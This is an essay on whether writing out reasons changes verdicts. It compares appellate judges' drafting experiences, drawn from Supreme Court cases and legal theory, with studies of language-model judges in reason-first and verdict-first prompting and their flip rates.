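# Whether Writing Out Reasons Changes the Verdict, in Judges and in Language Models

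## What would count as a verdict changed by writing reasons

Appeal courts usually publish opinions in which a judge gives the reasons for the court's decision. AI developers now use language models as judges too, to grade an answer, pick the better of two, or check work against a specification, and the model often writes an explanation as well. Many lawyers and AI developers expect that having to write reasons improves the decision. This is hard to test in a court, which cannot decide the same case twice, once with an opinion and once without, but anyone can run a language model both ways.

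In 1984 the US Supreme Court considered, in Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority, whether federal minimum-wage and overtime rules applied to the city's public transit authority. Eight years earlier, in National League of Cities v. Usery, the Court had exempted the "traditional governmental functions" of states from such rules. Five justices voted in private to exempt the transit authority too, and Chief Justice Warren Burger assigned the opinion to Justice Harry Blackmun. While drafting it, Blackmun found no good way to distinguish city transit from a commuter railroad, which the Court had recently and unanimously held was not a traditional state function. In June he wrote to his colleagues that he could "find no principled way in which to affirm" the lower court's ruling for the authority. He changed sides, and because the vote had been five to four, his switch changed the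 result. Louk reconstructed these events from the justices' papers in *Repairing the Irreparable* (2016).

In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) gave twelve language models short circuit designs and asked whether each design met its specification. The models had to give the verdict first and the reason second. One specification called for an XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its two inputs match, but the design was an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when they differ. Google's Gemma 4 answered "correct" and then wrote: "This is XOR. The spec asks for XNOR. The implementation is buggy." Mahmud found 15 replies like this, where a model gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite one. When the prompt asked for the reason first, all 15 verdicts were correct.

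Blackmun could take his vote back. Gemma 4 had already printed its answer.

### How a court and a model each arrive at a verdict

In an appeal, each side files written arguments, called briefs, and the judges read them along with the record from the lower court. Lawyers then argue aloud. At the Supreme Court, the justices then meet privately and take a first vote. The chief justice, if in the majority, chooses who will write its opinion; otherwise the most senior justice in the majority chooses. The author drafts the opinion, usually with help from law clerks, and circulates it. The other justices may join it, ask for changes or circulate a dissent, and any justice may switch sides until the Court publishes its decision.

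In 1992 Justice Anthony Kennedy was writing for a five-to-four majority that would have allowed clergy-led prayers at public school graduations. After several months he told Justice Harry Blackmun that "my draft looked quite wrong", The New York Times reported in 2004 from Blackmun's papers. Kennedy then wrote a new draft that struck the prayers down. Judges say "it won't write" about a result like the one he abandoned. The switch made Blackmun the senior justice in the majority, with the power to assign the opinion, and according to Education Week's *Change of Heart* (2004) he let Kennedy keep it.

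Some judges switch after reading someone else's reasons rather than after failing to write their own, and those switches don't belong in that class. Louk describes a 1982 case on energy regulation in which a seven-to-two majority shrank to five to four after Justice Sandra Day O'Connor circulated a dissent. Burger, who had assigned the majority opinion, was among those who left it after reading her reasons.

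A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step it computes a probability for each token that could come next, given the prompt and whatever the model has already written. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A verdict is one or a few of these tokens. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) sets out a way to measure how strongly a model favours one verdict at that point. The method adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that would mean "yes" to get Y, does the same for "no" to get N, and computes Y / (Y + N). If Y is 0.54 and N is 0.36, the result is 0.6, a slight lean towards "yes" that the printed word alone doesn't show.

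Each part of a language model's output can depend only on the text before it. If the verdict comes first, its probability depends only on the prompt, but if the reasons come first, it depends on them too. Gemma 4's remark about XOR could therefore affect a verdict that comes after it, though a model may favor one verdict so strongly from the start that no reasons it writes will change it.

A reasoning model can put its verdict at the top of its reply and still have reasoned at length beforehand, because its makers train it to produce a chain of thought, a stretch of working, before the visible reply. Five of the twelve models that Mahmud tested did this hidden reasoning, and asking them for the reason first changed their accuracy by only −1.3 to +3.1 percentage points. Three models that answered briefly gained 11 to 16 points from the same change.

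### Three orders, and what each comparison can show

A decider can write reasons before giving the verdict (reason-first), give the verdict before writing reasons (verdict-first), or give a verdict with no written reasons (verdict-only). Courts make many verdict-only decisions. *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function* (Oldfather, 2008) gives the examples of mid-trial rulings on evidence and the Supreme Court's refusals to hear a case.

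An ordinary appeal does not fit neatly into any of these, because the judge writes the opinion after the conference vote but before the judgment is published. The judge may therefore change the vote after writing the reasons, while a model that gives its verdict first normally cannot revise it. So a finding that verdict-first models ignore their own later reasoning does not automatically apply to judges.

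Comparing reason-first with verdict-first decisions tests whether order matters, since the decider writes reasons in both. Comparing verdict-first with verdict-only decisions tests whether the requirement to give reasons matters. That requirement may affect the verdict even when the reasons come afterward, because it is in place before the decision. A judge who must publish an opinion may vote more carefully than one who can rule in a single word, and a model processes the request for an explanation in its prompt before it answers.

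Comparing verdicts given after written reasons with verdicts given alone can't separate the effect of having to give reasons from the effects of writing them first and having more time to think. A judge who spends a month on a draft, for example, has also spent a month on the case. In an early experiment on model judges, reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 make 20 judgments of answers to ten mathematics questions. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of them, but in only 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem itself before grading. The gain is large, though the sample is small, and GPT-4 was working out the answer rather than defending a grade. The result favours thinking first but leaves open whether justifying a verdict helps.

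Mahmud went further in separating these causes by testing two changes, alone and together, on the three models that had gained most. One change moved the reason ahead of the verdict, and the other told the model to trace the circuit step by step. The first change alone raised accuracy by 8 points on average. Telling the model to trace the circuit after its verdict tripled the length of the output and lowered accuracy by about a point. The two changes together raised accuracy by 13 points, so the extra writing helped only when it came before the verdict. For GPT-4.1 mini, putting the short reason first raised accuracy by nearly 10 points, even though the typical reply was about as long as with the reason last (105 tokens against 100). Even this test cannot fully separate the effect of order from that of thinking time, because a model with no hidden reasoning can only think in the text it writes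 before the verdict.

The evidence on whether to ask for reasons at all is less consistent. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tested twelve model judges with and without a written rationale. When the judges assessed each criterion in a separate request, rationales lowered their average accuracy by 1.5 points, with every verdict category weighted equally. When they assessed all the criteria in one request, rationales raised it by 1.4 points. Much of that rise came from judges that had often failed to return a usable verdict and did so less often when they also had to explain it, which probably reflects better compliance with the output format more than better judgment.

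### A new result, a new rationale, a better result

After Blackmun switched sides, his June draft still claimed to keep National League of Cities. The Court then heard the case again, and the opinion he published in 1985 overruled that precedent. Both versions applied the wage rules to the transit authority, so a count of who won and lost would not show the change in rationale. That change mattered a great deal because later courts follow the rationale.

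Models also sometimes give the right verdict for the wrong reason. Mahmud audited 1,309 replies that had correctly called a design buggy, and 94% of them named the real defect. The others included replies from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 about a circuit with a faulty reset. Both models blamed a legal piece of code and never mentioned the reset.

A changed verdict is not necessarily a better one. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote its reasons first, it wrongly rejected 21 of the 114 sound designs, down from 61, but passed 16 of the 114 faulty ones, up from 3. Total errors fell from 64 to 37, but a team mainly concerned with keeping bugs out of the finished chip might prefer the old behaviour. In court, there is usually no independent way to check the verdict. Three justices wrote dissents in Garcia, and nothing in the archives can show whether Blackmun was right in March or in June. Oldfather gives another reason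 to doubt that writing improves the verdict, since a writer who has committed one line of analysis to paper may find the others harder to see.

### Why accuracy alone hides the changes

In an invented example, a model decides 100 cases without writing reasons and gets 60 right. It then decides the same cases again, writing its reasons first.

| | Right with reasons first | Wrong with reasons first | Total |
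|---|---|---|---|
| Right with verdict only | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Wrong with verdict only | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Total | 63 | 37 | 100 |

Of 100 verdicts, 15 changed from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. Accuracy rose by 3 points, from 60% to 63%, but the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict differs between two conditions, was 27%. The flip rate counts both kinds of change, while the gain in accuracy is the difference between them, so a small gain can occur whether few verdicts change or many.

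Something close to this happened with Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model in Mahmud's test. When it wrote reasons first, its correct verdicts rose only from 151 to 153 out of 228. But it missed 11 more bugs and wrongly rejected 14 fewer sound designs, so at least 25 verdicts changed.

The 27 flips in the invented example still do not show that writing reasons changed 27 verdicts. The same model might give different verdicts on a second verdict-only run. If it did so in 10 cases out of 100, some of the 27 flips would be due to random variation between runs.

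Verdicts can vary substantially between identical runs. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 choose between two models' answers to 500 prompts, writing its reasoning before each verdict. Yorke then ran the identical set-up again at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of tokens. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) changed on 21.2% of prompts. Between the first two runs, 56 prompts moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

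When Yorke asked for the verdict alone, it differed from the reason-first outcome on 41.6% of prompts. On a rerun, the reason-first set-up changed 21.2% of its outcomes and the verdict-only set-up changed 5.6%. Yorke averaged these rates to get a baseline of 13.4%, which leaves 28.2 points that reruns do not explain. Measured against the reason-first rate alone, the excess is 20.5 points. The excess is substantial either way, but it is not purely an effect of writing reasons, because the verdict-only prompt also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors. Most of the changes were moves into a tie, and only 4.0% of prompts switched from one winner to the other. Yorke had no correct answers to compare with, so we can't tell from these figures which set-up judged better.

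How often a judge changes its verdict over repeated runs depends on what it is judging. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's flip rate was zero on three of twelve questions and 46% on one about coding. Verdicts were far more consistent on Mahmud's circuits, which either meet the specification or do not. Three models each returned five identical verdicts on at least 93% of items, even with increased randomness.

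Consistency doesn't prove quality, since a judge can make the same mistake every time. Human judges are also inconsistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether verdicts stayed the same when the two answers swapped places, and human evaluators changed theirs on about a third of the harder comparisons.

We can't rerun a case to see how a judge would have voted without writing a draft, and this weakens every story about a judge who changed sides while drafting. At the conference on Garcia, Blackmun said he could go either way, so he might have voted differently a month later even without a draft. He also suspected that Burger had assigned him the opinion because Burger liked to give opinions to the least persuaded member of the majority. If chief justices often do that, the justices who draft opinions are the ones most likely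 to switch anyway.

### Two questions to keep apart

We can ask whether the stated reasons produced the verdict, or whether the verdict would have been different if nobody had required reasons. These questions resemble the old distinction between how a judge discovers a result and how the judge justifies it, but their answers can differ. Suppose a judge votes for a tenant out of sympathy, finds that no acceptable opinion will support the vote, and rules for the landlord on grounds a clerk supplies afterwards. Those grounds did not produce the new verdict, but the tenant would have won if the judge had not had to write an opinion. Now suppose another judge works through the case in her head, votes accordingly and writes down exactly that reasoning. Her reasons produced the verdict, but she would have reached it without writing them down.

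The first question is hard to answer for Garcia even though the papers are open. In May 1984, a month before Blackmun switched sides, his clerk Scott McIntosh sent him a long memo urging him to reach the opposite result. McIntosh had set out to draft a workable test for the original result, and came to doubt that one could exist. Louk gives the memo much of the credit for the switch. Blackmun may have changed sides because the opinion would not come together, because his clerk argued well, or because his clerk argued that the opinion could not come together. To answer the second question, we would need to know how Blackmun would have voted with no opinion to write, and no archive records that. For a model, we can answer the second question by running it again without the request for reasons, with enough repeats to measure how much the verdict varies between runs. The first question is harder,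 because a model's explanation can read well and still have played no part in the verdict.

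## How reasons could discipline a decision they did not produce

In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the legal philosopher Richard Wasserstrom pointed out that British and American opinions nearly always read as if existing rules had determined the result, regardless of how the judge reached it. He distinguished discovery, in which the judge arrives at a decision, from justification, in which the judge shows that the decision follows from accepted legal standards. As Oldfather recounts the argument, the two processes can be unrelated. A judge might think of the answer while looking at a sunset, but an honest description of the sunset would not show that the answer was legally correct. Wasserstrom therefore thought it was a mistake to attack opinions for misreporting how judges think, because judges do not write them to report their thinking.

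Martin Golding took the idea further by comparing the judge with a scientist. The chemist August Kekulé recalled that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed in front of a fire and saw the flames dance like snakes. The story explains how he got the idea, but chemists needed other evidence to know whether benzene is a ring. For Golding, a judge's hunch is a hypothesis, and writing the opinion is the experiment. The judge tries to derive the result from correct propositions of law, and whether the attempt succeeds doesn't depend on what inspired the hunch. Golding thought it unfortunate if a judge did not believe the reasons in the opinion, but he held that this did not affect whether the decision was justified.

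The comparison makes a written opinion seem a slightly stricter test than it is. Kekulé had no control over how benzene would behave in the laboratory, but a judge chooses which precedents to discuss and is the first to say whether the argument works.

Oldfather reports two criticisms of the distinction. One is that unsettled law can justify opposite results. If one line of precedent favours the landlord and another favours the tenant, either result will pass Golding's test, and the judge may have chosen between them for a reason that no judge would admit in an opinion, such as a party's race. The other is that hidden reasons mislead other people. A higher court may still reverse a trial judge who follows the published doctrine exactly, because it has a preference that it never wrote down. Experiments have found judges omitting factors that influenced them. In one, reported in *Justice Is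 Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), the defendant's characteristics affected the judges' decisions, but the written reasons never mentioned them.

The other criticism is that Wasserstrom and Golding took "the decision" to mean who wins, when the rationale is also part of what a court decides, as it was in Garcia. Two courts can both rule for a driver and still make different decisions. One might rule for him because he drove carefully, while the other finds that he drove badly but rules for him because the plaintiff was careless too, which defeats the claim in some places.

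If the rationale is part of the decision, a judge cannot finish deciding before working out the justification. Oldfather suggests that writing feeds back into the decision while the judge is still forming it. The judge might start with "the defendant wins", narrow that to "because the plaintiff was careless", and then work out which facts and rules support the finding. A problem at any stage can make the judge reconsider an earlier one, which usually changes the rationale or the wording and occasionally the winner.

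Oldfather does not think this happens in every case. When a convicted defendant argues only that the jury should have disbelieved a witness, an experienced judge knows at once that the appeal fails, and writing it up changes nothing. In other cases writing may make the decision worse, because the judge gives too much weight to whatever is easy to put into words. Oldfather worries most about judgments that depend on many details at once, such as whether a piece of evidence would prejudice a jury more than it would inform them. Judges also can't always tell in advance which kind of case they have, because one that looked easy at first may look hard halfway through the draft.

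### Four ways it could work

Feedback could come about in at least four ways. They differ in when someone has to write the reasons, whether anyone else has to read them, and whether the writer has to be the judge.

A judge who leans one way may switch sides after finding no grounds that other lawyers would accept. This is the justification constraint, the requirement to issue only results for which someone can write acceptable reasons. It can change a verdict even if the judge's real motive does not appear in the opinion. It works only while the verdict is still open, so it can affect a judge drafting after a conference vote but not a model that states its verdict before its reasons. A conscientious judge might drop an indefensible result even if nobody would see the opinion, though a less scrupulous one would need an audience. The constraint can also work when someone else writes the draft,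 provided that person reports any gap in the argument to the judge, as Blackmun's clerk did in Garcia.

Drafting can also expose something the judge had overlooked. She may remember testimony as settling the case, then find when she goes to cite it that the witness said something weaker. Or she may discover that a later ruling limited the precedent she was relying on. She could perhaps still write a passable opinion for her original result, but she no longer believes that result is right. Oldfather cites the psychologists Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia, who describe a similar process in practised writers. A writer sees that readers will not understand a key term, tries to define it, and realises that she has no clear idea of it herself, so she has to rethink the point. Inexperienced writers mostly set down what they already know and are less likely to discover anything by writing.

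On this account, the reasons must be written before the final verdict, but they don't have to be published, since a draft that is thrown away can reveal the same mistake. Who writes the draft matters a great deal. According to Oldfather, most American judges are now more likely to edit a clerk's draft than to write their own, so the clerk may be the one who learns from writing it. The medium could matter too. English judges have traditionally given their reasons aloud and largely unscripted, which gives them less chance to go back over a sentence and doubt it.

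Expecting readers may change how a judge thinks before she starts writing. HeraldNet's opinion column *Supreme Court majority must show its work in rulings* argues that knowing others will review and criticise the reasons is a crucial check on a judge's logic. Trial judges think in particular of the appeal judges who may reverse them. One judge called this motive for writing "woodshed avoidance", after an American expression for being punished. If expecting readers improves decisions, it should help verdict-first decisions as much as reason-first ones, but an unexpected request for reasons after the verdict should have no effect. Complete secrecy would remove the benefit, but having a clerk draft the opinion would not necessarily do so, because the judge still signs it and takes the criticism.

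Finally, a stated reason commits the court in later cases. Frederick Schauer made this argument in an article, *Giving Reasons* (1995), and again in a book, *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). A reason is nearly always broader than the decision it supports. If I say that I am carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast, you can expect me to carry one the next time rain is forecast. In Griswold v. Connecticut, the Supreme Court struck down a state law against contraceptives on the ground that it invaded privacy. Lawyers could then invoke privacy in cases that did not involve contraceptives, including Roe v. Wade, on abortion. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because other people will rely on either one. The commitment is only presumptive, so a court can justify departing from it or, as in Garcia, overrule itself.

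The Supreme Court failed to keep such a commitment after Shelley v. Kraemer. In that 1948 case it refused to let courts enforce clauses in property deeds that excluded buyers by race. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection restrains the state and not private sellers, so the Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes the state's own act when a court enforces it. Applied consistently, this reasoning would cover any will or contract with a racial condition, and any landowner who called the police on a trespasser out of racial hostility. The Court would not go that far, and in later cases like these it avoided mentioning Shelley. Schauer contrasts this with a 1992 ruling that the federal government may not compel states to administer a federal regulatory programme. By 2009 he had seen no sign of the Court backing away from the reason it gave in that ruling.

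A judge's stated reasons can commit the judge even if they were not the real ones. A judge who rules for a tenant out of pity but justifies the ruling with a general rule about leases has still given the next tenant a rule to quote. Sherwin notes that modern judges frankly admit to making law for future cases when they explain a decision. A judge who thinks ahead might therefore reject a convenient rationale because of the results it would produce in later cases, or choose a narrower one.

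Whether a judge writes the reasons before or after deciding matters little for this effect, because much of the constraint is on later decisions. Publication matters a lot, but it hardly matters who thought of the reason, since it commits the court even if it came from a clerk. A language model that treats each request separately has no such commitment unless someone shows it its earlier rulings.

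Some existing practices could help to separate these effects. Busy American appeal courts issue many brief opinions that are meant only for the parties and set no precedent. The court still has to draft an opinion that the losing side will read, but it does not commit itself to deciding later cases the same way. A judge who writes a private memorandum and then rules in one word keeps the benefits of drafting, but has no readers for the reasons and makes no commitment to later cases.

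### How many verdicts the constraint would change

In an invented example, a judge hears 100 cases. In 80 of them, she could write an acceptable opinion for either side. In the other 20, she could write one for only one side. She first leans towards that side in 12 of the 20 and towards the other side in 8. She switches sides in 6 of those 8, and in the other 2 she persists and publishes a bad opinion.

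Share of verdicts that change = share of unwritable leanings × chance of switching = 0.08 × 0.75 = 0.06

Having to justify her rulings has changed 6 in 100 of the judge's verdicts. In the other 94 she publishes the result she first favoured, and her reasons could be rationalisations in every one. Proving that they were would not show that the requirement was useless, because it changed the other six verdicts. Those six changes are also no evidence that she means what she writes in the other 94.

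The effect shrinks as the law allows more results. The judge in the example leans the wrong way in 40% of the cases with only one writable result, and switches in 75% of those. If both rates stay the same, the number of changes depends entirely on how many such cases there are:

| Cases with only one writable result | Unwritable first leanings | Switches |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 |
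| 5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the law allows either result in all 100 cases, the constraint changes nothing, however honest the judge is. Finding a mistake while drafting, or thinking of critical readers, might still lead the judge to change some of those verdicts, but the formula leaves those effects out.

It also leaves out what judges learn. Wasserstrom allowed that judges might adopt a way of reaching decisions because it produces more results they can justify. Suppose that after some years the judge in the example leans towards an unwritable result only twice in 100 cases. At the same rate of giving way, she would switch 1.5 times instead of 6, even though the need to justify her rulings now shapes her thinking from the start. A low count of switches could therefore mean either that the constraint is weak or that she has absorbed it.

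### Can a good writer justify anything?

The Legal Realists, a group of American scholars and judges prominent in the 1920s and 1930s, would have put nearly every contested appeal among the 80. Schauer breaks their view into two claims. The first is that judges usually sense the result they want before they consult the law. The second is that they almost always find legal support for that result when they look for it. The second claim sets the Realists apart, since even their opponents accepted that judges often want results the law will not support. In *Discovery and Justification in Science and Law*, Golding (1984) suspected that more people accepted the Realist account of judging than would admit it.

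In 1950 Karl Llewellyn, one of the leading Realists, collected the maxims that judges use to interpret statutes and found that almost every one had an opposite. One maxim tells judges to ignore a statute's legislative history if the wording is clear. Another tells them not to apply even clear wording literally if that would produce a result the legislature did not intend. A judge can therefore cite a maxim whether or not he or she wants to look at the history.

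Llewellyn was writing about disputes worth fighting over, and even there he thought the range of defensible results was often quite limited. Many Americans would like to pay their taxes later, but nobody goes to court to argue that "April 15" in the tax code means some other date. Cases like that drop out long before an appeal. The Supreme Court narrows the field further by choosing what it hears, and in its 2006 term it decided 73 cases with full opinions, out of 8,922 requests. Political scientists have found that ideology predicts its decisions better than legal text or precedent does. If the constraint is weak anywhere, it should be weak there, yet the switches by Blackmun and Kennedy both happened at that court. Those switches may be well known only because historians can read the justices' papers.

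Lower appeal courts hear many more cases with one plausible answer. Prisoners often have little to lose by appealing and don't have to pay their lawyer, so they bring cases that a paying client would abandon. These cases add to the 20 in the example but produce few switches, because judges rarely lean towards the hopeless side to begin with. The constraint matters when the law is fairly clear and the judge wants to rule against it.

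Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, offer some support for the Realists. They gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car-accident case from realistic papers, and varied the governing law. They found at best weak evidence that the law affected the decisions. They also found no sign that sympathy did, so the result does not show that judges simply follow their feelings. The study used only one case, and with about 30 judges on each side of a comparison, it could have missed a moderate effect.

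The better reply to the objection is that even when a judge can defend a result, the drawbacks of doing so may be too great. If a higher court has made a statement that weighs against the judge's preferred result, the judge can dismiss it as dicta, a remark that the earlier decision did not depend on. But the judge has to argue for that, while anyone on the other side only has to quote the statement. On an appeal court, a strained opinion may also lose a colleague's vote or provoke a damaging dissent. And the reason that supports the result may be one that the court does not want to apply in later cases, as in Shelley.

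On this view, the 0.75 in the example depends on how strongly the judge prefers an outcome and how skilled the writer is. A judge with a mild preference will give it up once the opinion becomes awkward to write, while one with a strong preference will keep writing. Skill makes a difficult opinion easier to write, so the constraint should be weakest for the best writers and for judges who employ them as clerks. It may be weaker still for a language model, which can produce a fluent defence of either side in seconds.

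Some experimental evidence suggests that certain results are harder to defend in writing than others. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, ran four experiments that included cases in which the formal rule and fairness favoured different results. According to a summary of the research in Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial decision making*, written justification pushed decisions towards the formal rule. If people could defend any result equally well, having to write a defence should not have favoured one kind of result over another.

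### Letting the parties do without reasons

Juries already decide without giving reasons, and between 1989 and 1996 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit disposed of about 60% of its cases in summary orders. In *With no reason*, Zamir (2024) proposes letting both sides in a civil dispute agree to a ruling without reasons, subject to the court's approval. Zamir argues that this would ease the burden on the courts, and suggests ways to reduce the disadvantages.

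Schauer's account of commitment gives another argument for silence. A court that gives a reason commits itself in future cases whose facts it doesn't yet know, and sometimes it will do better to wait. *Within the Sound of Silence* argues similarly for using reasons more deliberately, and suggests that the Supreme Court's silence in the same-sex marriage cases of 2014 could encourage democratic debate.

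Critics of unexplained rulings usually have more powerful courts in mind. The Gulf Today opinion column *Supreme Court's silent opinions undermine its legitimacy* (2025) objects to consequential Supreme Court rulings issued without explanation. It argues that in a system built on precedent, people cannot know what the law is unless judges explain their decisions. This objection is strong when a ruling affects the whole country. It is weaker for a contract dispute between two companies that both want a quick answer, although later litigants with the same problem would lose a precedent they never agreed to give up.

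The parties would lose something too, because the judge would no longer have to find out whether the result can be justified in writing and would have less to fear from critical readers. Short opinions would preserve some of that discipline without setting precedent, but they would save the court less time.

Zamir's proposal requires both sides to agree, and they may not value reasons equally. If writing pushes judges towards the formal rule, a litigant with a sympathetic story and a weak legal case should be glad to do without an opinion, while the opponent, whom the rule favors, should insist on one.

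## Judges' reports of opinions that "won't write"

Long before anyone tried to measure the effect, judges described reaching decisions that they then could not justify in a written opinion. In 1981 Alvin Rubin, a federal appeals judge, reviewed *The Ways of a Judge* by his fellow judge Frank Coffin. Rubin wrote that most judges had had an experience Coffin described. They read the briefs, study the record, decide to affirm or reverse, and start writing the opinion. Then they find that "it won't write", meaning, in the passage that Oldfather quotes, that they cannot reach the result they want "in acceptable professional form".

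Patricia Wald gave a fuller account in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* in 1995, after about fifteen years on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. She wrote that judges may agree on a result after argument, but the true test comes when one of them reasons it out on paper. She thought it "not so unusual" for that judge to adjust or switch the intended rationale, or even the result, because "it just won't write".

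Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court had written much the same in 1957. He said that he knew no better test of a decision than putting it into writing, and that a judge "often discovers that his tentative views will not jell". The Federal Judicial Center's *Judicial Writing Manual* (1991), a guide for new federal judges and their clerks, repeats Traynor's remark. Canadian lawyers also know the phrase. A passage published by Alexi, a legal research company, pairs it with a 1999 opinion in which Justice Claire L'Heureux-Dubé suggested that writing reasons may itself guarantee a better decision.

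### What changed, and what went wrong

Rubin describes a judge who has to give up a result, while Wald also includes judges who keep the same winner but change the rationale. Her word for the mildest change is "modulate", which presumably covers narrowing an opinion so that it decides less. None of these passages names a case.

The judges also disagree about what goes wrong. Some point to mistakes about the facts or the law. Shirley Abrahamson's *Judging in the Quiet of the Storm* (1993) quotes the federal appeals judge Charles Merrill, who said that writing can bring "misconceptions or oversights" to light. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago, was among those who pointed to the logic. He wrote in 1995 that reasoning that seemed sound in the head may look "half-baked when written down", partly because the writer starts to wonder how readers will react. Traynor and Wald also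 considered the opinion's effect as a precedent.

The justification constraint explains only some of these cases. A judge who finds that she misremembered the record may change her mind, but she could have done so by rereading the transcript without writing an opinion. Rubin's judge still wants the original result but can't defend it, while Traynor's judge might be able to defend it but doesn't want the rule that would follow. Because judges use the same phrase for all of these cases, even an exact count of opinions that "won't write" would not show how often the need for acceptable reasons kept a judge from reaching the result she preferred.

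### An order written before the opinion

Judges gave most of these accounts after they knew how the draft had turned out, but Posner once said in advance that writing an opinion might change his mind. In June 2012, sitting as a trial judge in a patent dispute between Apple and Motorola, he cancelled a trial due to start the following Monday because he had tentatively decided to dismiss the case. He held back the judgment until he had written a full opinion, "because in the course of that preparation I may change my mind". He didn't change it, and dismissed the case later that month.

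The order is good evidence of what Posner believed, because he acted on that belief by delaying a real judgment. He can't have thought a change very likely, though, or he would have kept the trial date. One order also can't show how often drafting changes a result. To find that out, judges would have to record tentative results in many cases before drafting, so that they could be compared with the final judgments.

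### How far to trust the testimony

A judge is more likely to remember a draft that failed than the dozens that went smoothly. Wald wrote 40 to 45 published opinions a year. If "not so unusual" meant one in twenty, she would have reworked about two a year, and the same side would still have won in some of those cases. But she gave no figure, and Traynor's "often" is no more precise.

An estimate by Harry Edwards, who sat on the same court as Wald, helps narrow the range. According to Abrahamson, Edwards thought about half of all appeals were easy, with a single right answer. In another 35 to 45%, each side had a plausible argument, but research showed one to be stronger. In the remaining 5 to 15%, the arguments stayed evenly matched. Judges rarely lean the wrong way in easy cases and can defend either result in evenly matched ones, so most of the opinions that won't write should come from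 the middle group.

Posner (2013), in *Judicial Opinions and Appellate Advocacy in Federal Courts*, thought that a mainstream judge could write a respectable opinion for either side in a substantial fraction of the civil appeals argued before his court. He still believed that writing matters, because searching for words gives the writer new ideas. His testimony therefore gives more support to the view that judges discover things by drafting than to the view that they run out of acceptable reasons.

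The story also makes judges look good. Rubin attributed the experience to judges' professionalism, background and ideals. Wald acknowledged that judges write partly to shore up an "arguably shaky" authority over elected leaders, and Posner complained that judges are not candid about how they decide and like to pass for technicians. These witnesses are also not independent of one another. Rubin chaired the board of editors for the 1991 manual and Wald sat on it, while Coffin and Posner were among the judges the Center interviewed. Their agreement may reflect only a shared professional tradition.

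Wald is the most believable of them because so much of what she says about judges is unflattering, and someone who wanted to make judges look good would have left it out. She describes them settling old scores in their opinions, bargaining over doctrine and concealing awkward issues.

Even an honest judge can't know how the case would have ended without a draft, because clerks do more research and colleagues comment during the weeks or months of writing. Only comparing judges who write with judges who don't, as Zhuang Liu did in a later experiment, can separate the effect of writing from these other influences. Published opinions rarely help, because judges tidy them up. Under the 1991 manual, judges should give only the final decision and its reasons, and leave out the missteps.

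### The same judges on writing towards a result

Elsewhere in the same article, Wald seems to say the opposite. In virtually all cases, she says, the judge "shapes her raw material". By the time an appeal judge sits down to write, she knows who will win, and she tells the facts as a story to convince the reader that the outcome is right.

Wald's example is the case of Joseph Steffan, a gay midshipman who had to leave the US Naval Academy. The majority and the dissent worked from the same case record. The majority, which ruled for the Navy, opened with two pages of regulations before mentioning Steffan's name. Wald's dissent began with his outstanding record as a midshipman and did not reach the regulations until more than a quarter of the way through.

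In an earlier dispute over a Foreign Service officer named Krc, one panel of her court found that his agency had dismissed him for his sexual orientation, not his conduct. The board that had ordered his reinstatement dealt only with misconduct, so under that finding it had no power to hear the case. The case went back to the trial court and returned with no new evidence, but a second panel found that the agency had dismissed him for his conduct. Both panels managed to write their opinions, even though their findings contradicted each other.

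Wald reconciles her two accounts by saying that judges can choose only results for which they can reasonably mould the facts and the law into a coherent story, and that a skilled storyteller has more results to choose from. If that's right, a judge first shapes the material to fit the result and reconsiders the result only if that fails. Opinions that "won't write" would then be the occasional cases where the shaping fails.

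A finished opinion reveals little about this process. Posner tells judges to announce the result at the end, because an opinion that opens with "We affirm" looks like a rationalisation. He admits that this advice is about rhetoric, since the judge will have settled the outcome, at least tentatively, before writing. A judge can therefore decide the verdict first and still publish an opinion that gives the reasons first. A language model with no hidden reasoning cannot rearrange its answer in this way.

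Abrahamson, a Wisconsin Supreme Court justice, thought that writing restrains judges only if the opinion reflects the court's true thinking and is not "simply a cover-up". That condition seems too strict, since a judge who hides the real reason still has to find an acceptable one to write down. But her doubt is reasonable when the judge writes very well. Robert Leflar, a law professor and judge, argued that Benjamin Cardozo, one of the most admired American judges, kept his social and economic reasoning for his books and relied on conventional legal grounds in his opinions.

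### When a clerk writes the draft

If struggling to write an opinion changes judges' minds, it matters who writes the draft. In *A Practical Guide to Appellate Judging*, Côté (2015), writing after 27 years on Canadian appeal courts, calls an attempt at a draft the "acid test" of a tentative conclusion. He says that a judge who merely reads someone else's draft "has not tested it". He compares drafting to the way builders crush samples of concrete and tear out any section whose sample proves too weak. Testing legal reasoning, he says, takes even more experience than testing concrete and should not be left to apprentices.

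In American courts, law clerks often draft the opinions. Posner describes what can happen when a clerk, halfway through a draft, finds a problem that nobody noticed before the vote. Reporting it would mean admitting that the clerk had advised the judge badly, so the clerk may "paper over the problem". The clerk may also see the job as writing a brief for the side the judge has chosen. In either case, drafting has exposed the flaw, but the judge, who could change the vote, never hears of it. Some judges deal with the drafting clerks through a senior clerk, so two people have to pass the problem on before the judge learns of it.

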